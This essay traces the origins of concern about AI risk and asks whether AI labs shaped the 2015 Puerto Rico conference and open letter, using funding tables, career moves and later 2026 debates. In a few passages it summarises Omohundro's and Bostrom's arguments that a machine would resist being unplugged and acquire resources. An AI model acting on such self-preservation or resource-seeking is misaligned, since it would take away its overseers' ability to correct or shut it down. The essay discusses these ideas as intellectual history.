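Elon Musk paid for the first large programme of AI safety research before he co-founded OpenAI. The EA Forum's *Elon Musk* mentions both his 2015 gift to FLI and his part in founding OpenAI. It would be true to say that a co-founder of OpenAI funded the programme, but without the dates this makes it look like a lab's project.

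Musk did not run an AI lab in January 2015. In the emails made public through his lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman first suggested an AI project to him in May. Musk may have been considering such a project earlier, but the grants went to outside researchers and gave him no claim on their results.

Musk had other commercial interests. Tesla was developing driver assistance in 2015, and a car maker has reason to care who is liable when software causes a crash. One grant, of $116,974, went to Peter Asaro of The New School to study liability for autonomous systems, with the aim of making them beneficial "without stifling innovation". Tesla might have welcomed that aim, but the grant was less than 2% of the total.

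| Payer | For what | Amount | Link to a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | The conference | Probably about $145,000 | Former investor in DeepMind |
| Musk | Research grants, announced after the letter | $10 million, of which up to $6 million in the first round | Investor in Vicarious, later co-founder of OpenAI |
| Open Philanthropy | Additional grants in the first round | $1,186,000 | Its main backer had co-founded Facebook and invested in Vicarious |

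All three funders had links to labs, but no lab provided any of the money. Moskovitz had left Facebook in 2008, and his foundation's money arrived months after the letter, too late to affect its wording.

Open Philanthropy held one opinion that a lab would have liked. It listed as a risk of its grant that attention to AI safety might lead to "counterproductive regulation", although it expected such grants to make this less likely overall. Open Philanthropy was a foundation worried about AI, so opposition to hasty regulation isn't a reliable sign of a company's influence, even though readers would probably take the same sentence from Google as proof of lobbying.

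### Who later joined a lab

Several of the academics and researchers in San Juan later worked for labs. The list below relies on what they and their employers have made public. It dates their jobs only by year and is probably incomplete.

| Person | In January 2015 | Lab | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francesca Rossi | Professor, Padova | IBM | 2015 |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Doctoral student, Harvard | DeepMind | 2016 |
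| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student, Berkeley | OpenAI | 2017 |
| Murray Shanahan | Professor, Imperial College London | DeepMind, while keeping his university post | 2017 |
| Richard Sutton | Professor, Alberta | DeepMind, while keeping his university post | 2017 |
| Nicholas Hay | Doctoral student, Berkeley | Vicarious | By 2018 |
| János Kramár | Researcher, FLI | DeepMind | By 2019 |

Seven of the 49 people from universities and existential-risk organisations, or 14%, moved to the labs. Steinhardt and Roff also appear to have worked briefly at OpenAI and DeepMind respectively, and counting them would raise the total to nine, or 18%. The share was higher among those whose skills the labs most wanted. Three of the five doctoral students moved, as did three of the ten professors in AI or machine learning.

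Many of the central figures stayed out of the labs. Russell, Dietterich, Selman and Tegmark remained at their universities, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares remained at MIRI. Bostrom stayed in academia, as did Evans after finishing his doctorate. Dewey moved to Open Philanthropy, where he led its work on the risks of advanced AI. Of the five people credited with drafting the priorities document or giving it "major input", only Kramár is known to have joined a lab later.

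Ilya Sutskever is not in the table because he moved from one lab to another, leaving Google to help found OpenAI in December 2015. He now runs a third lab, Safe Superintelligence, according to the Generative AI Newsletter's *Ilya S now CEO of Safe Superintelligence*. James Manyika, who joined Google in 2022, is also left out because he was at McKinsey, not a university, when he attended.

### Reading a later job back into 2015

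A job that someone took in 2017 can't have caused them to sign in 2015. Only the expectation of a job could have, and we would need separate evidence of that. The later jobs in the table therefore don't show that these seven were industry people all along.

Christiano can't have been expecting his later job at OpenAI, which didn't exist when he was in San Juan. Krakovna went to DeepMind to work on AI safety, a subject she had helped to make respectable by co-founding FLI, and her concern about it seems to have led to the job. Rossi is the most likely to have been expecting a job in industry, because she moved to IBM within the year and might already have been talking to the company in January. But FLI still listed her under Padova in July, and nobody from IBM is known to have been in San Juan or to have commented on the priorities document.

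The 14% also needs a comparison group of AI researchers of the same age and speciality who neither attended nor signed. If 14% of them had also joined a lab by 2019, the table would give no evidence that going to Puerto Rico affected anyone's career. Without that comparison, the table may only show that companies were hiring AI researchers.

A weaker inference about the job market still holds. Anyone who followed the field in January 2015 knew that companies were competing for researchers, and Google had already bought the start-up that Sutskever founded with Geoffrey Hinton. In 2016, OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million, about ten times the average FLI grant, which had to fund a whole project for up to three years.

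A doctoral student in machine learning therefore had some reason to be polite about Google in public, and so did a professor who wanted to place students there. But the labs also needed professors to train the people they hoped to hire, so the politeness may have gone both ways. This pressure would have been much the same if Google had sent nobody to San Juan.

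## Who held these views first

To find out whether the academics in San Juan held these views before the labs did, we can look for the earliest dated text that makes each argument and check who was paying its author at the time.

"AI risk" covers several claims, though, and they have different histories. Someone can expect machines to overtake human intelligence and welcome it, or want safer software and think superintelligence is a fantasy. The signatories of the 2015 letter asked only for more research, a view that is much easier to find in earlier texts than a fear of extinction. The method also favours people who publish, because a founder who had discussed worries about AI only in private would seem to have come to them late.

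### Good and Omohundro

Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, said that the idea of a machine far cleverer than people "goes back at least to IJ Good", a British statistician who once worked under Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many writers date to 1965, describes a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine than itself, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

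Good saw the danger but was keen on the machine. In his opening sentence he wrote that human survival depended on building one early.

Good appears to have drafted the paper while consulting for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research body, although the title page makes it look purely academic by giving his employers as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, a public research centre. Flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces a note in which he dated the first draft to April 1963 and thanked a typist at the Institute. His CV, which Virginia Tech keeps online, lists him as a consultant there from 1962 to 1964 and at Oxford only from 1964. He had also spent a few weeks around 1959 advising IBM, partly on an early neural network. That seems to be the oldest link between this argument and a computer company, but it is far too weak to support any conclusion.

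Good did not explain why a machine might resist control, but Omohundro (2008) did in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any task, so even a robot designed only to win at chess has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. The priorities document later used the same argument. Omohundro also included self-improvement among these tendencies, and argued that they will be "present unless explicitly counteracted".

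Omohundro had put the paper online in November 2007, more than two years before DeepMind existed. At the time he ran his own small firm in Palo Alto, Self-Aware Systems, and was neither a professor nor an employee of a large company.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up the panel later quoted in the priorities document. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then the society's president, convened the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI asked the members to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the long term. According to *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), one group studied near-term problems, another the more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third law and ethics. After several months of emails and phone calls, they met at Asilomar in California in February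 2009.

In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The long-term group proposed publicising "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and redirecting attention to shorter-term problems. The panel agreed, however, that research on verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was.

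When Horvitz, a researcher at a large company, first led the field's discussion of this danger, he and his co-chair, Selman, reported that it was probably small. That doesn't fit the claim that industry spread alarm. A software company does have more to gain from calm than from alarm, but most of the panel's members were professors, and Horvitz and Selman mention no disagreement between the professors and the company researchers.

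The panel's other topics also appear in the priorities document. They include liability for the mistakes of autonomous systems, weapons targeting, privacy, criminal uses of AI, and the handover of control between machines and people. At least four panel members (Horvitz, Selman, Thomas Dietterich and Oren Etzioni) went on to sign the 2015 letter. Much of what the letter's signatories asked for had therefore been written down by August 2009, the year before DeepMind was founded, although Microsoft was already involved by then.

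### From Copenhagen to *Superintelligence*

By August 2011, Jaan Tallinn had told a conference in Copenhagen that machines more intelligent than people would wipe us out, according to *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a physicist's post on the blog Backreaction. The physicist admitted that she wasn't taking the subject very seriously, and didn't see why she should mind if a more intelligent species took over.

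The host was the Foundational Questions Institute, a physics research funder founded by Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Less than three years later, both men set up FLI with Tallinn. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price has written in the *New York Times* that he shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen that summer, and that Tallinn told him about his fear of AI. In 2012 Price and Tallinn founded CSER with Martin Rees. Two of the three founders were Cambridge professors, but by Price's account Tallinn, the DeepMind investor, pressed the worry about AI on him.

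Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek all worked for universities when the *Independent* published their article on 1 May 2014. They argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few small institutes was studying the problem. Their argument didn't come from the labs, but some of their evidence that it was urgent did, since they cited self-driving cars and the assistants on people's phones as signs of a race between technology companies.

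Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in July. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, sets out its central argument, which combines two claims:

- Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Nothing in logic prevents a machine as clever as Einstein from wanting only to count blades of grass.
- Machines with very different final goals would still share some intermediate ones, such as surviving, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. This is close to what Omohundro had argued.

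If both are true, intelligence alone would not make a superintelligent machine kind, and the machine would have reasons to take things that people need. Bostrom concluded that catastrophe was the default outcome unless designers chose the machine's goals very carefully.

Several people connected with the letter disputed parts of this. Robin Hanson, who was in San Juan, saw no plausible way for one project to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more effort on a technology reliably speeds it up, an assumption that Bostrom's model of a sudden takeoff required. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter, thought AI research might hit a wall of complexity. People involved in the conference had been arguing in public about the most alarming claim, and not all of them had adopted it from Bostrom.

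Bostrom worked for Oxford, but Khatchadourian reports that he founded his institute there with financial support from James Martin, a futurist who had made millions in technology.

| Statement or event | Date | Who employed or funded those responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Good's paper | Drafted 1963, published 1965–66 | A defence research institute, then Oxford and a public laboratory |
| Omohundro's paper | 2007–08 | His own company |
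| AAAI panel | 2008–09 | Microsoft and Cornell (the chairs) |
| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge (Price and Rees); Tallinn was an investor |
| Article by Hawking and colleagues | May 2014 | Cambridge, Berkeley and MIT |
| *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | Oxford, at an institute founded with Martin's support |

Only one entry has a lab employee among the people responsible. But the record isn't purely academic either. The two latest entries are the only ones whose authors all worked for universities throughout, and both came out after Google bought DeepMind, although Bostrom must have written much of his book before the sale.

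### DeepMind's founders before DeepMind

Shane Legg was thinking about superintelligent machines for years before he had a company. He told TIME for a 2023 profile that he had first predicted human-level AI more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected it in about 2028. This is a late recollection, and the prediction was about timing, not danger.

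His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence*, which he completed in June 2008 at the university in Lugano, Switzerland, is a better record. Most of it is mathematics about AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that learns to act as well as possible in an unknown environment. He also considered the "big picture implications" of superintelligent machines and asked whether they deserved more study. That is milder than a warning, but he wrote it about two years before DeepMind was founded.

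The thesis also brought him into contact with the people who were warning about AI. The Lecture List's *Machine super intelligence*, a notice for his October 2009 talk in London, mentions that he had won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He had also received a grant from a Swiss public research fund and was working at University College London. The UK Transhumanist Association, whose members hoped to improve human beings through technology, hosted the talk. The last item on his outline was the question "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?"

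Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. The titles of their talks were about building and measuring intelligence, not controlling it. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) also lists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, who would both be in San Juan, as speakers. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names MIRI, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as the event's founders.

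Legg was much blunter in an interview the following year. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease. He put the chance that badly made AI would kill everyone within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. But he doubted that researchers could make such machines safe before they understood how the machines would work. Legg was trying to build one, so this opinion suited his interests, though it may also be correct.

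Most people in the field would have thought less of Legg for talking about superintelligence. He told TIME that many people found such talk "completely bonkers" and that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had thought his forecast "pretty crazy". But it may have been good for business in 2010, since a start-up needs only a few believers with money and the Summit was a good place to find them. An unsigned entry in the database LittleSis says that Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing. A wish to promote the company can't explain Legg's 2008 thesis, though.

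The early record is mostly about Legg. Little from before 2014 shows what Hassabis and Suleyman thought about the danger, and it would be a mistake to attribute the views in Legg's blog posts and interviews to all three founders.

### The ethics board and the Edge essay

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the technology news site *The Information* reported that DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board as a condition of the sale. If they did, that is stronger evidence of their concern than anything they wrote, because a seller who sets awkward conditions risks losing the buyer. It would also mean that the concern spread from a start-up to Google, rather than from Google to the universities.

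A year after the report, when the conference took place, Google had still not said who was on the board or what the board could forbid, so agreeing to it may have been a small concession. It is also unclear whether the founders wanted the board because they were worried about superintelligence or about more ordinary misuse, such as surveillance or weapons.

In January 2015, the month of the conference, the website Edge published *General Purpose Learning Machines*, an essay by the three founders (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015). They wrote that they had "for years" been arguing that AI was advancing fast, and that they had also been "standing up for the idea" that its safety and ethics mattered. Legg's earlier statements support this in his case. The essay did not mention the ethics board, which would have been their best proof.

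The essay is also far calmer than Legg had been on his own, so the company's public statement made the danger sound smaller than its co-founder had thought it was. The founders complained of "doomsday images" in the media, denied that human-level AI was just around the corner and expected the remaining problems to take a generation of researchers. They didn't mention extinction. Legg had become a Google employee between the interview and the essay, which may have made him more careful. But he was also writing with two co-authors, for general readers familiar with films about killer robots.

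### Who influenced whom

There are at least three ways to explain how DeepMind's founders and the academics came to support the same letter.

One possibility is that academics persuaded the founders, in which case the founders should have begun to worry only after the academics warned them. But Legg was worried before most of these warnings appeared. His thesis and his London talk came before CSER, the article by Hawking and colleagues, and *Superintelligence*, so none of these can have converted him. He may have read Good, or Bostrom's earlier work, but the only influence he named to TIME was Kurzweil's book. Academics may have persuaded Hassabis or Suleyman, but both already worked with Legg.

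Another possibility is that the founders gave the academics credibility. If so, the academics should have held their views first, with few listeners, and respectable support should have come only after DeepMind succeeded. The order of events fits this quite well. In 2009 leading AI researchers were sceptical. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and the newspaper article, FLI's launch and Bostrom's book all came within about six months. But 2014 was also the year of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine that Hawking and his co-authors used as the occasion for their article, and both universities and companies had been producing striking results in deep learning. To settle this, we would need professors who say that DeepMind's support changed their minds, or at least made them willing to sign.

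Another possibility is that the founders and the people warning about AI both drew on one earlier circle. If so, we would expect personal contact from before DeepMind existed, with neither side clearly first, and there was plenty of such contact. Legg had worked for Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur with whom he popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel co-edited the conference volume that contained Omohundro's paper. Bostrom joined an online group of futurists called the Extropians in 1996, as did his later colleague Anders Sandberg, and a year later he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, according to Khatchadourian. He also spoke at the Singularity Summit. These people read the same books, went to the same few meetings and sometimes gave each other prizes.

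The shared circle best explains the views of DeepMind, MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Tallinn, but not those of the AI professors. Horvitz and Selman's panel attributed the idea of an intelligence explosion to "futurists and science-fiction authors", as outsiders to that circle would. Russell, the letter's senior drafter, seems to have come to the subject through reading. The third edition of the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, published at the end of 2009, has a few pages on the risks of AI and cites Omohundro's paper. Norvig was by then at Google, so even this early academic source has a lab employee as co-author. Late in 2014 Russell argued in his own terms that the trouble with advanced AI is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of goals that don't quite match ours. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* preserves the passage,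 in which he also makes Omohundro's point about survival and resources.

The most likely history is that the fear of superintelligence developed among futurists, philosophers, programmers and a few rich enthusiasts, some of whom started a lab while others started institutes, and that a few professors then took up the argument from the published texts. DeepMind's success probably helped make them respectable to the rest of the field, but the dates are only consistent with this and do not prove it.

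### Having an idea and getting a hearing

Omohundro published his argument in a volume of conference papers, and few people outside the field noticed. Six years later Bostrom made much the same point in a bestseller. Brundage thinks the book deserved its success because it was clearer and more rigorous than the earlier writing, but he also mentions its endorsements from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Both had made their fortunes in technology, though neither was running an AI lab. Hawking had no company supporting him, and he could get an article about AI into a national newspaper more easily than Legg could.

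The labs could attract attention without a publicity campaign by building things that worked. In 2011, Legg said he expected the study of AI's dangers to "remain fringe" until people began to believe that human-level AI might arrive in their lifetimes, and he thought progress in the field would lead them to believe it. In their Edge essay, Hassabis and colleagues credited "a string of stunning successes" with improving the climate for ambitious AI research, and said the tone of press coverage had also changed.

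That progress would have made the professors' warnings sound more plausible even if nobody at DeepMind had ever mentioned safety, or if the founders had thought the warnings were nonsense. The extra attention is therefore weak evidence of what the founders wanted.

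## Does industry's presence show that the concern was industry's?

People can use the presence of lab employees in San Juan to support two opposite arguments. A reader who distrusts the AI companies might argue as follows.

1. The labs helped to shape the letter.
2. They stood to gain from it.
3. The academics would not have made the statement without them.
4. Readers should therefore discount it as the industry's message.

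A reader who takes the warnings seriously might answer with a shorter argument.

1. Academics gave the warning before today's leading labs existed.
2. It therefore cannot be industry hype.

The first premise of the argument for distrust is true only in a weak sense. Lab employees sat on the organising committee and commented on the priorities document, though none of them drafted it. They had a chance to change the text, but nobody has yet identified a sentence they changed.

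### What a lab could gain

A lab could have wanted several things from the letter in January 2015. Prestige was the easiest to get. DeepMind was best known for a program that played *Breakout*, so its founders benefited from appearing on the same list as Stephen Hawking. The letter could also have helped with recruiting, since a talented student with doubts about building powerful machines might have preferred an employer who admitted to some as well. Google could also use goodwill from journalists and the public.

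Influence over future rules would have been worth far more. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* describes a kind of regulatory capture in which companies influence which risks get attention and whose expertise counts, so they don't need to write every rule. Governments that later want advice are likely to ask the people who helped draw up a field's first list of problems.

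Taking part also had risks. Probably few members of the public thought of DeepMind as dangerous at the time, and the letter brought alarming headlines. If one of Google's systems later hurt somebody, the victim's lawyer could point out in court that senior employees had signed a text about avoiding "pitfalls". A company could also get most of the benefits without organising anything. Yann LeCun earned Facebook much the same credit by signing the letter.

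There is no known published memo or email in which someone from a lab explains why the company took part. FLI published its own purpose. Galef wrote that it had wanted AI builders to "engage with each other and experts in economics, law and ethics", but that was the host's reason for inviting them, and the guests may have had others. The second premise is therefore true only in the sense that the labs could benefit, which doesn't show why they took part.

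### Whether the academics would have spoken anyway

FLI itself provides some support for the third premise. In *The AI Wars*, which FLI published that December, Conn (2015) wrote, "At the start of 2015, few AI researchers were worried about AI safety". Conn added that this changed quickly, and mentioned the growing popularity of Nick Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference and two open letters. FLI had held the conference and published the letter, so it had reason to think they mattered. Still, if few researchers were worried in January, most of the professors who signed were probably not about to write such a letter themselves.

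The drafters, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had already co-written a blunter warning in 2014, and nothing suggests that they needed DeepMind's encouragement to write another. They may have needed DeepMind's involvement to get other professors to sign. The premise is therefore probably false for the drafters and uncertain for the signatories.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would go too far. The labs could have drawn attention to a message that came from someone else, just as a publisher can make a book famous and profit from it without writing it.

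### The argument from dates

The shorter argument depends on the phrase "today's leading labs". The letter came before OpenAI and Anthropic, but not before Google DeepMind, whose founders helped organise the conference. Anyone arguing from dates should cite the papers from before 2010 instead of the letter, and should say "some academics", because many others were sceptical.

The conclusion would not follow in any case. Sunburn is older than the companies that sell sunscreen, but an advertiser can still exaggerate it.

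The blogger Scott Alexander makes a better argument from dates in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He notes that the company leaders themselves gave the same warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei, for example, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, eight years before he co-founded Anthropic. This is good evidence that Amodei did not make up the fear to sell Anthropic's products, though it doesn't show how he uses it now.

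Some of the companies' critics accept that the executives are sincere. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the latest warnings were not "just marketing hype" and that the people giving them believed what they said. He added that this was no reason for anyone else to believe it, and sincere people can be wrong about the end of the world.

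### Research on industry's influence over academics

Researchers have studied how companies influence academics, though mostly in years after 2015. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, whose methods became public through lawsuits. They took four aims that a company can have in funding academics from the literature on tobacco, and looked for signs of each among technology companies. The same four aims are a useful checklist for the San Juan conference.

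| Aim | What tobacco companies did | The labs and San Juan |
|---|---|---|
| Look socially responsible | Jurors in a 1990 trial in Mississippi saw a list of the universities that had received the industry's grants | Possible, since lab employees' names appeared beside Hawking's |
| Influence universities' events and decisions | Imperial Tobacco withheld money from a Toronto law conference after law students helped to bring charges against a shop for selling tobacco to a minor | Lab employees helped to organise the conference, but no lab is known to have paid for it |
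| Influence what scientists study | The industry's research council steered money away from the effects of smoking and towards the basic science of cancer | Three lab employees commented on the research agenda, but no lab paid for the grants |
| Find receptive academics | Philip Morris looked for European scientists without tobacco ties who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke | No sign of it; FLI was looking for receptive people at companies |

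Abdalla and Abdalla measured the technology companies' reach by going through the published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI since 2015, the figure was 19 of 33 (58%). When they also counted past jobs and money received as a student, the shares rose to 125 of 148 (84%) and 32 of 33 (97%). Ten of the 17 position papers on AI and society that they found in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with such a tie.

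These figures show that ties were common, but not that companies singled out ethicists. Among all professors working on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money, also 58%. The CVs of another 118 gave too little information to classify them. The wider measure also includes ties from any point in a career, so it would count Murray Shanahan and Richard Sutton as industry-linked at San Juan because of jobs they took in 2017.

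Abdalla and Abdalla think that repeated contact in a friendly setting, or dependence on someone's money, can change what academics want to study even if nobody intends it, and they do not claim that the companies meant to corrupt anyone. When colleagues objected that peer review would catch any bias, they replied that medical researchers also had peer review and did not consider it a solution to tobacco money. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

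The comparison with tobacco has another problem when applied to the Puerto Rico letter. Tobacco companies paid for research that made their product look safer. Under the hype theory, AI companies do the reverse and make their product look dangerous so that it seems more powerful. Tobacco's history fits the charge of distraction better, because the industry also paid for studies suggesting that people got lung cancer from keeping pet birds. A critic could say that the AI industry uses superintelligence in the same way, to distract from nearer problems. But those problems take up more than half of the priorities document's main text, so it would have been a poor distraction from them.

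Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, and described the corporate influence there in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). By this account, technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" since 2016 to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. They would accept voluntary principles, or mild rules that called only for technical adjustments, but they opposed bans.

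The main example concerns the Partnership on AI, which Google, DeepMind and other large companies founded in 2016. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement on software that helps courts decide whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed any use of such software, while the draft treated its bias as fixable with better data. Ito complained in private that the partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab remained a member.

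Mustafa Suleyman, who had been on the San Juan organising committee, was the partnership's founding co-chair. According to Ochigame, he and Ito discussed in early 2019 how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", and both claimed their intentions had been nobler at first. If so, Suleyman may have been sincere in 2015 and still have helped build something that later served the companies.

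The Intercept also gives an example of a company supporting a concern it didn't create. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork had long worried about discriminatory advertising when Microsoft's managers encouraged her to study it. The managers were developing a new advertising system and wanted to offer a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame thinks Dwork's intentions were honest.

Some critics say that companies talk about extinction to keep attention away from harms such as bias, whereas Ochigame says that companies talked about bias to avoid bans. Both may be right, but then we can infer little from a statement's subject about whose interests it serves. It is more useful to ask what a company would have to do differently if it agreed with the statement. A company that agreed with the 2015 letter would not have had to change anything it did.

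### A shared culture

Other researchers focus more on the community that worries about AI than on who employs its members. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call it an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, technical research and prize competitions, and found that its members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which helps keep their ideas in circulation.

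If they are right, counting the delegates in San Juan by employer is a bit misleading, since some of the people counted separately as "industry" and "academia" had been reading the same websites for years. Academics in this community may be independent of Google's money without being independent of each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* raises a similar worry, that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside the universities lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes to remedy this by requiring researchers to publish their materials, so that outsiders can check claims the community now accepts on trust and reputation.

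Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres are more hostile. They group seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they trace all seven to "first-wave eugenics" and place Elon Musk and Sam Altman in several of them. That is a serious charge against the ideas, but it doesn't support the claim that the labs invented them, because the history they trace begins long before the labs existed.

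CSER's co-founder Huw Price (2023) similarly called a *Washington Post* article dismissive because it treated the danger as purely hypothetical and quoted critics to whom such claims "sound closer to a religion than research". People can hold a belief with religious fervour and still be right, though their fervour is a good reason to ask them for evidence.

Gebru and Torres's paper appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday* as Ahmed and colleagues' paper. The editors argued that what computer scientists can say in their own journals seems "constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

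None of this research is about the Puerto Rico letter. Neither Abdalla and Abdalla nor Ochigame mentions FLI or the conference, and the four areas that Ahmed and colleagues studied do not include conferences or open letters. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's own institute, DAIR, does mention FLI, but because of a $665 million donation from a cryptocurrency fortune, made years after the conference. So this research can help a reader know what sort of influence to look for in 2015, but it can't show that there was any.

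### The charges in 2026

The argument about motives became much louder in September 2026, after Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and Altman and Musk responded favourably. Critics accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture, distracting the public from other harms, and hyping their products.

David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they could slow down without anybody's permission. If they refused to do so until they got the regulation they wanted, he said, it would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall, a conservative outlet that agrees with him, quotes his post at length in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Sacks also argued that the companies had selfish reasons to be cautious, since they would face large liability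 claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers prefer predictable software. Vice-President JD Vance has likewise said that the companies are "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

Karpf, whose politics differ from Sacks's, also doubts that Anthropic is a neutral adviser. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Sacks concludes that Anthropic should stop asking for its preferred rules, while Karpf concludes that somebody else should write them.

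Writers such as the journalist Karl Bode make the charge of distraction. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he argued that the press's obsession with doomsday hides a deadlier problem, the collapse of the regulators who are supposed to protect the public. He mainly criticizes journalists, so his complaint could be justified even if every executive were sincere.

Alexander's essay replies to all three charges. He summarizes the hype theory as the claim that an AI clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough to help with your business. His main evidence against it is a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. One advantage of a survey over an open letter is that people usually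 answer without first seeing how famous colleagues answered. But this survey dates from 2024, so it can't show what researchers thought in 2015.

He is less careful about Geoffrey Hinton. He presents Hinton as having had no affiliation with a major AI company, but also mentions that Hinton left a job at Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Hinton signed the 2015 letter with Google's name beside his own. His resignation makes his later warnings more independent, but not his earlier signature.

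The 2015 letter seems to play little part in this quarrel. Sacks's post doesn't mention it, Kayser-Bril starts his history in 2023, and Alexander begins with the survey and the careers of individual researchers. The 2026 accusations of seeking regulatory capture and advertising superintelligence also fit the letter badly, because it neither calls for regulation nor mentions superintelligence.

### A letter that companies did endorse

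Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026, and it is an industry statement by any definition. On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both officially endorsed it. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives, and Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* counted 1,293.

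| | Open letter, January 2015 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Anyone who wanted to | Employees of AI companies |
| Lab employees | 22 of the 112 printed names (20%) | All |
| Companies that endorsed it | None known | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Request | More research | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development |
| How it describes the danger | "Pitfalls" | AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" |

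Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who were in San Juan, signed both letters. The second letter is more alarming, although only company employees signed it. So industry's presence doesn't always make a text milder, and the mildness of the 2015 letter is weak evidence that the labs diluted it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives another reason to doubt that industry's presence shows the concern was industry's. He would have liked the 2026 letter to be more explicit about the threat to human survival, but he praised its wording because people could sign it without accepting any particular view of the danger. He thought a stronger text would have had fewer signatories, and FLI faced the same tradeoff in 2015.

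The 2026 signatories had also answered Sacks's challenge before he made it, writing that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. Sacks thinks the two leading companies are far enough ahead to ignore that pressure. They disagree about the size of the lead and how fast others could close it, so knowing Amodei's private motives would not settle the question.

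### Where a claim comes from and whether it is true

Google once made the mistake of treating a claim's origin as a test of its truth. Abdalla and Abdalla recount how a non-profit called the Campaign for Accountability published research critical of Google, including a report on academics the company had funded. Google questioned the work because Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, was paying the campaign. Oracle's money was a good reason to check the report carefully, but it had no bearing on whether a professor had taken a grant from Google.

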